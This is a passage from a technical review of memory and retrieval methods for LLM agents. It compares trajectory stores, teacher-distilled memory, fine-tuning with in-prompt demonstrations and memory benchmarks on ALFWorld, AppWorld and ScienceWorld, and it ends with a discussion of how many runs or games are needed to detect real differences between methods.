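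Other tests on recent models gave mixed results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 12 to 14 points from a full trajectory in the experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, though every task was a rewrite of a stored one. GPT-5-mini lost about two points from raw trajectories in Allard and colleagues' tests on the simulated phone. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), agents did AI research tasks with experience from earlier ones. For a GPT model, the average score over three attempts rose by 0.063, but the best of the three rose by only 0.022. Memory mostly improved the weaker attempts, which fits Allard and colleagues' finding that lessons make an agent more consistent. The paper also describes agents that stuck with a wrong early judgement because it was preserved in their memory, and that would have done better starting fresh.

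A strong model's gain probably depends on whether the record contains something the model could not work out itself. *Experience Rot* (2026) built tasks that agents could not do without their earlier experience, and tested six models on them. Valid experience made the tasks possible in all four forms tested: the earlier conversation, a memory file, the three best-matching entries of that file, and a saved Python script with notes. Much of the gain disappeared when the experience was out of date, and agents that had used a tool more often relied more on their experience.

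### Memory from a stronger model

A small model is poor at building its own memory. It rarely succeeds, so it has few good trajectories to store, and its summaries tend to miss key steps. A stronger model can supply the memory instead.

In their single-trial ALFWorld test of RAP, Kagaya and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B the memory of GPT-3.5's training successes. Llama 2's success rate rose from 20.9% to 27.6%, or from 28 games to 37, while GPT-3.5 gained 26 games from the same memory. They did not test Llama 2 with a memory of its own successes, so the result shows that one model can use another's experience, but not that a stronger model's experience works better than the model's own. GPT-4o-mini also gained 4.9 points on WebArena from SkillWeaver functions that GPT-4o had written.

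In *DuoMem*, a stronger model writes the summaries once, in advance, and the small model receives those closest to its task description. The whole collection takes up a few megabytes. Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Agent Memory Distillation*, found that handing over a strong model's experience in existing formats did little for a small one. Their system, AMD, therefore turns the successful trajectories of a "teacher" model into three kinds of memory for a "student":

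- **Workflow memory** is a short written strategy for a whole task, with placeholders for names and other values. The software retrieves one at the start by comparing task descriptions.
- **Subtask memory** is working code for one part of a task, such as logging in, along with what the app returned. The student splits its task into at most six parts and receives one example for each.
- **Function memory** is an example of a correct call to one function. The software adds it to the error message when the student's own call to that function fails.

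One AppWorld task was to approve this month's payment requests on Venmo, a payment app, and move the remaining balance to a card. Without memory, the student collected all 38 pending requests, whatever their date. With the workflow, it kept only the 19 from the current month but got stuck on a date-comparison error until it ran out of steps. The subtask examples supplied working date code. The student then crashed because the app returned the balance in an unexpected form, and the function example fixed that.

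On AppWorld, workflows alone raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a student with 4 billion weights, from 14.9% to 22.0%. Adding subtask memory brought it to 47.0%, and adding function memory as well brought it to 49.4%. When Kim and colleagues replaced the code in the subtask examples with descriptions in words, the full system reached only 23.2%. Memory built from the student's own successes gave 16.1%. Increasing the number of examples per subtask from one to five lowered success from 49.4% to 33.3%.

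Within the Qwen3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model gained the most from memory, at 34.5 points. The 1.7-billion model reached only 21.4% with memory. The 8-billion and 14-billion models reached 51.8% and 52.7%, but they had less to gain because they started higher.

The best teacher was not always the strongest model. The table shows AppWorld success rates in percent.

| Teacher | Teacher alone | Qwen3-4B with its memory | Qwen3-8B with its memory |
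|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 14.9 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 47.0 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.6 | 38.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0 | 49.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 29.8 | 39.3 |

The larger student did better with stronger teachers, but the smaller one did best with GPT-5-mini, which solved only half the tasks itself. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a remaining gap in ability between the 4-billion-parameter student and the strongest teachers.

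These figures have a flaw, because a student could retrieve memory that the teacher had made from the same task. Students that beat their teacher, as Qwen3-8B did with GPT-5-mini, had this advantage. When Kim and colleagues excluded each task's own memory, Qwen3-4B reached 46.4% on AppWorld and kept most of its gain. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, the gain fell from 23.0 points to 15.5. Even the stricter AppWorld figure may be too high, because the benchmark includes variants of the same scenario and the check removed only the task's own memory. Access to worked solutions also did not guarantee success. GPT-5.5 had solved 91% of the tasks, so its store held a solution to nearly every one, but Qwen3-8B still failed 41% of them.

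### Why fine-tuning alone fails on new types of task

If small models are poor at using demonstrations, one answer is to change the models. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the work it should do. Ferraz and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here r is the width of the narrow matrices and α sets the size of the adjustment. With their r of 8, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs about 65,000 new numbers, where changing W itself would mean adjusting 16.8 million. The training minimises

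−Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

which is small when the model gives high probability to each action aₜ that the expert took after the history hₜ.

The model was trained only on successful expert trajectories from the easy tasks, which in ALFWorld are placing an object, cleaning and placing one, and examining one under a lamp. After training, Ministral completed 98.6% of new easy games and 34.4% of hard ones. It had completed none of the hard games before training, while the frozen model completed 47.5% of them when given two retrieved demonstrations.

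Ferraz and colleagues attribute the drop to over-specialisation. No trajectory in the training set involves heating, so the model can predict every expert action without learning how to use a microwave. It instead learns the sequence that completes a cleaning or placing task. The effect is clearest in Qwen 2.5-7B, where fine-tuning raised success on easy games from 35.6% to 86.3%, but success on hard games fell from 23.0% to 21.3%.

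### Training with demonstrations in the prompt

The remedy is a small change to the training examples. Before each one, the software retrieves two trajectories by task description, exactly as it will in use, and puts them in the prompt as a memory block m. The training then minimises

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | m, hₜ)

Now the model can often predict the expert's action more easily by reading the demonstrations in m, so training rewards it for doing so. At test time, the software retrieves from a store of hard trajectories, and the model can use them in the same way to carry out a procedure it was not trained on.

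The table gives success rates in percent on hard tasks, after training on easy ones. Every condition with retrieval used two demonstrations from the hard store.

| Model and game | Retrieval only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, retrieval added afterwards | Retrieval during training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B, ALFWorld | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ALFWorld | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
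| Qwen 2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M, ALFWorld | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |
| Ministral 3-8B, ScienceWorld | 18.8 | 15.6 | 28.1 | 42.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ScienceWorld | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 6.2 | 7.8 | 23.4 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M, ScienceWorld | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.5 | 29.7 |

For Ministral on ALFWorld, training with demonstrations beat adding them afterwards by 21 points, or 13 games of 61 (95% confidence interval 10 to 34 points), so the advantage is real but its size is uncertain. Gemma could hardly use demonstrations when frozen or after ordinary fine-tuning, but it completed nearly three-quarters of the hard games after training with them. On ScienceWorld, the same training did not help Gemma, and Qwen 2.5-7B's 6-point advantage over adding retrieval afterwards could be due to chance.

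Training with this method takes more compute because every example is longer. It also needs to continue past the usual signal to stop, which is a rise in error on held-out data. When Ferraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for 50 passes through the data, its errors in predicting expert actions on held-out trajectories began to rise after the first few passes, but its success rate in the games often kept improving for much longer.

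### What the trained model needs from the store

To find out what Ministral had learned from training, Ferraz and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the store. The success rates are percentages on hard tasks, averaged over three seeds, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Trajectories in the store | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 3.1 |
| Expert, easy tasks only | 41.5 | 9.4 |
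| Expert, five per hard task type | 83.6 | 54.7 |
| Expert, all hard tasks | 91.8 | 47.9 |
| Hard tasks, from Qwen2.5-70B | 90.2 | 38.0 |
| Failed or successful first attempts | 60.7 | 4.7 |
| First attempts and five expert per type | 70.5 | 14.1 |
| First attempts and all expert hard tasks | 93.4 | 29.7 |

With an empty store, the model did no better on ALFWorld than one with ordinary fine-tuning (31.1%), and much worse on ScienceWorld, where ordinary fine-tuning gave 14.6%. The training had therefore taught it to use demonstrations rather than to do tasks such as heating or cooling things, and had made it dependent on demonstrations. With only 15 trajectories in the store, it scored 83.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 91.8% with 1,805. Trajectories from a larger language model worked almost as well on ALFWorld as those from a scripted expert.

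### Learning from failed first attempts

The rows on first attempts come from a test in which the agent tried each hard task, the software stored the attempt, and the agent tried again. On ALFWorld all 61 stored attempts had failed, but the model trained with demonstrations completed 60.7% of the games on the second attempt, twice its rate with an empty store. Of the other two versions of Ministral, the frozen one stayed at 0% and the one with ordinary fine-tuning stayed at 31.1%.

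The failed attempts evidently came from the weaker model before fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned versions complete about 31% of these games without memory. A failed trajectory from the same game can still be useful, since it may record which cupboards the agent opened and what was in them. Some of the gain may also come simply from having a memory block in the prompt, as the model always did in training. Easy trajectories raised its success to 41.5% even though they don't show the missing procedure.

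Failed trajectories added little when good demonstrations were available. Adding them to the full expert store gave 93.4% success, about one game more than the expert store alone. Adding them to the store of 15 expert trajectories lowered success from 83.6% to 70.5%.

On ScienceWorld, the first attempts did not help when used alone, and adding them to the expert stores sharply lowered the trained model's success, from 47.9% to 29.7% with the full store and from 54.7% to 14.1% with the small one. Only two of the 64 attempts had succeeded, and 29 had received the game's lowest possible score. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the model's training on ScienceWorld was too uniform for it to learn how to handle failures.

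The search may also be a cause. It compares task descriptions, and an earlier attempt at the same task matches perfectly. The ScienceWorld test includes up to five similarly worded variations of each task, so failed attempts could fill both places in the prompt, leaving no room for expert trajectories.

### Training the search instead of the model

In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) freeze the language model and train the component that selects its input. To answer a question, GPT-4.1 writes a plan and a second model carries it out with tools such as a search engine and a code runner. The system then stores a case, which consists of the question, the plan and whether the answer was right. A case is much shorter than a full trajectory, so the results are only indirect evidence about retrieving trajectories.

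Plain similarity search would return the cases with the most similar questions. Memento instead trains a small neural network to estimate Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed on question s if it has case c as a reference. The agent receives the cases with the highest estimates. After the attempt, the outcome r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the network learns by reducing

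L = −r · log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) · log(1 − Q(s, c))

Suppose the network gave a case a Q of 0.8. If the agent succeeds, the loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22, and the network changes little. If the agent fails, the loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61, and the update sharply lowers the case's Q for questions like this one.

This signal is crude because all the cases in a prompt are credited with the same outcome, whichever one helped. A case also gets credit when the agent would have succeeded without it. Cai and colleagues' ProactAgent avoids the second problem by comparing runs with and without the search.

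Zhou, Chen and colleagues ran the agent for five rounds on about 3,200 questions from seven sets. In the last round it got 84.5% right without cases, 84.9% with cases from similarity search and 85.4% with cases from the trained network. The network beat similarity search in every round, but only by 0.6 to 1.0 points, or 19 to 32 questions. Even without cases, the agent improved by 5.8 points over the five rounds, so most of the rise did not come from the cases. Another comparison in the same paper shows a larger gain, from 72.2% without cases to 78.5% with four. These results are hard to reconcile, so it is uncertain how much the cases themselves help.

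Results levelled off after four cases. In a separate test, the agent stored cases from four of the question sets and answered questions from the other three, which differ in style. It scored 4.7 to 9.6 points higher than it did without cases.

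## Do elaborate memory systems beat a plain store of trajectories?

On games and tool-use tasks, agents with a plain store of past trajectories have mostly done as well as agents with elaborate memory systems, and often better. The few systems that beat the plain store tend to build on it, for example by letting the model discard unhelpful examples. It is hard to tell how much these additions help, because the tests are small and differ in ways unrelated to memory.

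### Memory that grows over a stream of tasks

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turns existing benchmarks into streams of tasks. An agent works through the tasks in a fixed order, the software stores an entry after each one, and the agent can draw on everything stored so far. Four of the streams are interactive: ALFWorld (134 games), BabyAI (112 tasks of moving around a grid and handling objects), ScienceWorld (90 tasks) and PDDL (60 planning puzzles).

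The plain baseline, ExpRAG, saves each task with the agent's actions and the result. For a new task, it uses an embedding search to find the four most similar records and puts them in the prompt. A variant, ExpRecent, uses the latest records instead of the most similar ones. ReMem also starts from retrieved records, but besides thinking and acting, the model can write a line such as "Think-Prune: 1,3", which removes the first and third records from its prompt. It can think and prune several times before each action.

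Wei and colleagues compared these with established systems, including AWM and Mem0, which extracts facts from past interactions and keeps them up to date. The table shows average success rates, in percent, across the four interactive streams.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no long-term memory) | 32 | 22 | 27 | 57 |
| Mem0 | 31 | 33 | 22 | 50 |
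| AWM | 30 | 34 | 23 | 49 |
| ExpRecent | 39 | 49 | 34 | 58 |
| ExpRAG | 46 | 43 | 51 | 63 |
| ReMem | 50 | 50 | 51 | 78 |

ExpRAG beat all six established memory systems with every model, by 6 to 26 points. ReMem's lead over ExpRAG ranged from 0 to 15 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most recent records worked better than the most similar ones.

The next table breaks the results down by environment. Each cell gives the success rates of ReAct, ExpRAG and ReMem, in that order.

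| Model | ALFWorld | BabyAI | PDDL | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 / 59 / 66 | 48 / 56 / 53 | 22 / 17 / 22 | 34 / 53 / 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 / 38 / 51 | 43 / 46 / 56 | 13 / 28 / 25 | 30 / 61 / 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24 / 65 / 69 | 35 / 54 / 49 | 32 / 43 / 43 | 16 / 42 / 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 / 74 / 92 | 57 / 62 / 73 | 75 / 72 / 83 | 44 / 46 / 62 |

Plain retrieval helped most on ALFWorld and least on the planning puzzles, where it did worse than ReAct with two of the four models. ReMem's large lead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not come from pruning alone, because ReMem, unlike ExpRAG, also lets the model reason between actions.

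Some scores suggest that the set-up handicapped the weaker entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ReAct completed 2% of ALFWorld games, while GPT-3.5, a much older model, completed 44% in the RAP study in a single attempt without a memory. Gemini may have been failing on something like the required output format, which a demonstration would fix. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, AWM and two versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that keeps a running sheet of tips, have identical scores in all four environments, which would be unlikely if their memories had influenced the agent. The established systems may have lost partly because Wei and colleagues' versions of them barely worked.

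The clearest case for doing more than plain retrieval comes from a test that stored failed attempts alongside successful ones. On ALFWorld with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ExpRAG's success rate fell from 59% in the main test to 25%, while ReMem's fell from 66% to 57%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ExpRAG held up on ALFWorld (76%), but on ScienceWorld it dropped from 46% to 27% while ReMem rose from 62% to 69%. ReMem evidently copes better with stored failures because the model can discard bad examples.

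### A benchmark with no system of its own

In *EvoMemBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 memory systems on a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They weren't proposing a system, so they had less reason than most to favour one. Their six datasets separate memory within a task from memory across tasks, and memory for facts from memory for actions. The datasets that test action memory across tasks cover tool use in four simulated apps (200 tasks), web search (270 questions) and ALFWorld (200 games, not the usual 134). The memory grows as the agent works through one category of task, then starts empty for the next.

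The simplest systems look up past records by word matching (BM25) or with embeddings. A-MEM writes notes on past interactions and links related ones. The success rates below, in percent, are averages of the published category scores, weighted by the number of tasks in each category. The last column is the published average rank among 16 entries over all twelve categories, and lower is better.

| | Tool use | Web search | ALFWorld | Average rank |
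|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 45.0 | 65.9 | 67.5 | 11.8 |
| BM25 | 63.5 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 6.9 |
| Embedding search | 65.5 | 70.0 | 75.5 | 5.7 |
| A-MEM | 56.5 | 73.3 | 82.0 | 5.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 68.5 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 5.4 |
| AWM | 54.5 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 7.2 |
| SkillWeaver | 46.5 | 68.1 | 67.0 | 12.2 |

Embedding search, A-MEM and ReasoningBank rank almost equally overall, but the results vary by task. On tool use, embedding search added 20 points, and only ReasoningBank did better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar calls with similar parameters recur in these tasks, so a past case is nearly a template. On web search, plain retrieval trailed A-MEM, AWM and ReasoningBank by three to five points. On ALFWorld, embedding search, AWM and ReasoningBank finished within two games of one another, and A-MEM led them by 11 to 13 games.

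SkillWeaver ranked below the agent with no memory, perhaps because this benchmark doesn't include the advance exploration it relies on.

Experience from one app usually helped in another. Transfer between types of ALFWorld task was less stable and sometimes hurt performance, which fits what Ferraz and colleagues found when they filled the store with the wrong group of tasks.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also conclude that memory helps more on difficult tasks, citing a set of 884 questions about rules and facts that the agent has to learn from a supplied text. The best memory system raised accuracy on the hardest third from 0% to 13.0%, while on the easiest third no system matched the 52.1% that DeepSeek scored without memory. But they had sorted the texts by DeepSeek's own score without memory, so the same agent would probably have improved on the hardest third and done worse on the easiest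 if it had simply tried again without memory. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of memory.

Plain retrieval has also worked well for recalling facts from long conversations. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, searched the raw history and reordered the results before a model read them. This method ranked first among memory systems in six of seven settings, by 0.13 to 5.53 points. The raw passages contained the necessary evidence more often, which made up for the model using them less efficiently. Answering questions about a conversation differs from choosing actions, so this is only indirect evidence about agents.

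### A store of the agent's own successes

The plain stores that Ferraz and colleagues tested held thousands of scripted expert trajectories, which most real tasks lack. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, instead let an agent fill its own store. They started GPT-4o-mini with a few human-written trajectories (18 for ALFWorld), had it attempt training tasks, and added each successful trajectory to the store. At each step, the agent received excerpts from the trajectories whose goal, plan and reasoning were most like its own.

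They also tried two ways of improving the store. One grows five stores in parallel and, each time the number of attempted tasks doubles, replaces the worst-performing store with a copy of the best. The other scores each trajectory τ by what happened when the agent had it in the prompt:

Q(τ) = Σᵢ oᵢfᵢ / Σᵢ fᵢ

The sums run over the tasks for which the software retrieved τ. The outcome oᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and fᵢ is the number of retrievals during task i. A trajectory retrieved five times in one solved task, twice in another and three times in a failed one has a Q of 7/10. For each training task, only the successful trajectory with the highest Q stays. The score is meant to filter out trajectories in which the agent succeeded despite bad decisions, because they make poor examples.

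Sarukkai and colleagues tested on separate tasks and averaged over five runs. In InterCode-SQL, the agent answers questions by querying a database, and in Wordcraft, it combines elements to make new ones. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| Plus every success | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Best store copied | 91 | 78 | 64 |
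| Best trajectories kept | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Both methods | 93 | 82 | 69 |

On ALFWorld, saving every success accounts for 16 points of the 20-point gain, about as much as switching from GPT-4o-mini to the larger GPT-4o, which completed 88% of tasks with the human examples alone. Better selection added the other four points, but the reported spread across runs was three points for the combined method. Both selection methods require five times as many model calls during practice, and after 100 training tasks the combination did slightly worse than saving everything (81% against 84%). Selection mattered more on Wordcraft, where keeping the best trajectories added eight points.

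Most of the improvement came in the first quarter of the training tasks. The few human examples also helped. On Wordcraft, an agent that started with an empty store never caught up with one that started with those examples, even after 4,000 tasks.

### Scores collected from different papers

In the most striking comparison favouring plain retrieval, Ferraz and colleagues set their ALFWorld result for Qwen 2.5-7B beside scores other papers report for the same model.

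| Method | ALFWorld success (%) |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 17.1 |
| No memory (Ferraz and colleagues' own run) | 29.9 |
| Mem0 | 33.6 |
| A-MEM | 34.7 |
| MemoryBank | 40.3 |
| Reflexion | 42.7 |
| Plain trajectory retrieval | 83.6 |

They caution that the set-ups may differ, so readers should treat the comparison as qualitative. There are signs of this in the table, where ReAct scores lower than an agent with no examples and several figures come from third parties who reran someone else's system. The retrieval agent also had a large store of expert trajectories, which Reflexion doesn't use. Wei and colleagues left MemoryBank out of their tests because its purpose is recalling facts.

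The 83.6% is also the best result from many settings, and the model may have seen ALFWorld in training. The score fell sharply when the demonstrations were in plain text instead of JSON. A-MEM's scores, 34.7% here and 82.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in *EvoMemBench*, likewise depend on the model and the set-up as much as on the memory.

Ferraz and colleagues draw a modest conclusion, that researchers should test a new memory system against a strong simple baseline before crediting its complexity for any gain. *Evo-Memory* supports that advice with a controlled comparison. Several studies haven't followed it. Ye and colleagues, for example, compared Auto-Dreamer with ten baselines, none of which simply retrieves whole trajectories. (ExpeL comes closest, since it combines retrieved trajectories with written insights.)

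### Differences that have nothing to do with the memory's design

Many of these tests build the memory from the test tasks. This can help an agent because later tasks resemble earlier ones, or hurt it because the memory starts empty. Ye and colleagues tested both an empty memory and one filled in advance from other trajectories, though on different ALFWorld games. Starting empty, AWM completed 32.8% of games, against 30.8% without memory. With the prefilled memory, it completed 66.9%, against 24.5% without memory. ExpeL and *Memp* showed the same pattern. An agent that fails 70% of its games has little worth saving at first, so tests that start with an empty memory partly measure how good the agent is without memory.

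Task order also affects success rates. Wei and colleagues ran ALFWorld and ScienceWorld from easy to hard and from hard to easy. ExpRAG's average success rate was 57% in the first order and 69% in the second, a difference larger than most of the gaps that papers report between systems. ReMem's rates were 77% and 81%.

Test tasks also tend to resemble one another. AWM's lead on WebArena came partly from tasks that share templates, and ALFWorld's test games are so close to its training games that Ferraz and colleagues' fine-tuned model beat the scripted expert, which completed 89.6%. In *Evo-Memory*, ReMem gained more over a baseline on datasets whose tasks were more alike (the correlation was 0.72 using Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 using Claude 3.7 Sonnet). An agent whose work varies more would probably gain less from any of these memories.

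Studies also differ in how the system learns whether an attempt succeeded. AWM and ReasoningBank normally ask a language model. Wei and colleagues supplied the true result, and Ye and colleagues replaced ReasoningBank's judge with the game's own reward. Using true results makes a comparison cleaner, but it probably favors plain retrieval most, given how far ExpRAG's performance on ALFWorld fell once its store included failures.

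Differences in what the agent sees and can do also affect these comparisons. The size of AWM's lead over BrowserGym on WebArena, for instance, depended on the page format that BrowserGym used. On ALFWorld, AutoManual, a 2024 system that writes an instruction manual from practice, tells the agent at every step where it is and what it's holding, and supplies ready-made functions for finding and placing objects. It reached 91% with these aids and help from GPT-4 Turbo, while Sarukkai and colleagues reached 93% without them. AutoManual also allowed 50 actions, including any spent on reasoning, while Sarukkai and colleagues allowed 30 and didn't count the reasoning their agent does at every step.

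Li and colleagues propose that papers report separately what the search found, what the software selected from it, what the agent received, and what the agent checked in its environment. Readers could then at least tell whether two systems differ in their search or in their prompts.

### How large a gap can 134 games show?

Suppose two agents each play the 134 ALFWorld test games once. The standard error of a success rate p over N tasks, as set out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is

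SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

For p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25 / 134) = 0.043, or 4.3 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 6.1 points. At the usual 5% significance level, the gap must exceed 1.96 × 6.1 = 12 points, or 16 games, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Near a success rate of 85%, the threshold is about 8.5 points. At a 50% success rate, it is about 15 points for the 90 ScienceWorld tasks in *Evo-Memory* and about 18 points for the 60 planning puzzles.

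At a 50% success rate, a true gap of 12 points would fall short of the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap, the true gap has to be about 17 points at that success rate, or 12 points at an 85% success rate.

By this standard, ExpRAG's 33-point lead over AWM on ALFWorld with Gemini 2.5 Flash is well beyond chance, and so is ReMem's 18-point lead over ExpRAG with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ReMem's 13-point lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro is barely beyond chance, and its leads of seven points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and four with Claude 3.5 Haiku could be due to chance.

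A paired test is somewhat more sensitive, because both agents play the same games and the test uses only those where their results differ. Suppose they differ on 20 games. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12%, so the better agent needs a net lead of ten games, or 7.5 points, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Ferraz and colleagues used a paired test, McNemar's, when they compared ways of training on the hard tasks. Most other papers publish only totals, so readers cannot run a paired test on their results.

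Repeating each experiment also helps, but it only averages out the agent's randomness and doesn't enlarge the sample of games. That randomness can be considerable. In Ferraz and colleagues' retrieval tests on ALFWorld, the standard deviation across three seeds was typically 1.6 points but reached 6.2. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 trajectories, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the runs identical. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

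Agents that build their own memory need even more runs, because every run produces a different store. On the database questions, Sarukkai and colleagues found that five identical practice runs ended with noticeably different success rates. An early success changes which later tasks the agent solves, and therefore what it stores. *Evo-Memory* has no error bars. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure variation across seeds or task orders, and that some of their margins on ALFWorld are small.

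*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) estimates how many independent runs per method it would take to settle such comparisons on ALFWorld, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. It uses the gaps between methods in nine papers on self-improving agents. Detecting the median gap of 3.4 points would take 19 runs per method. The upper-quartile gap of 6.6 points would take six, and the lower-quartile gap of 1.2 points would take 152.
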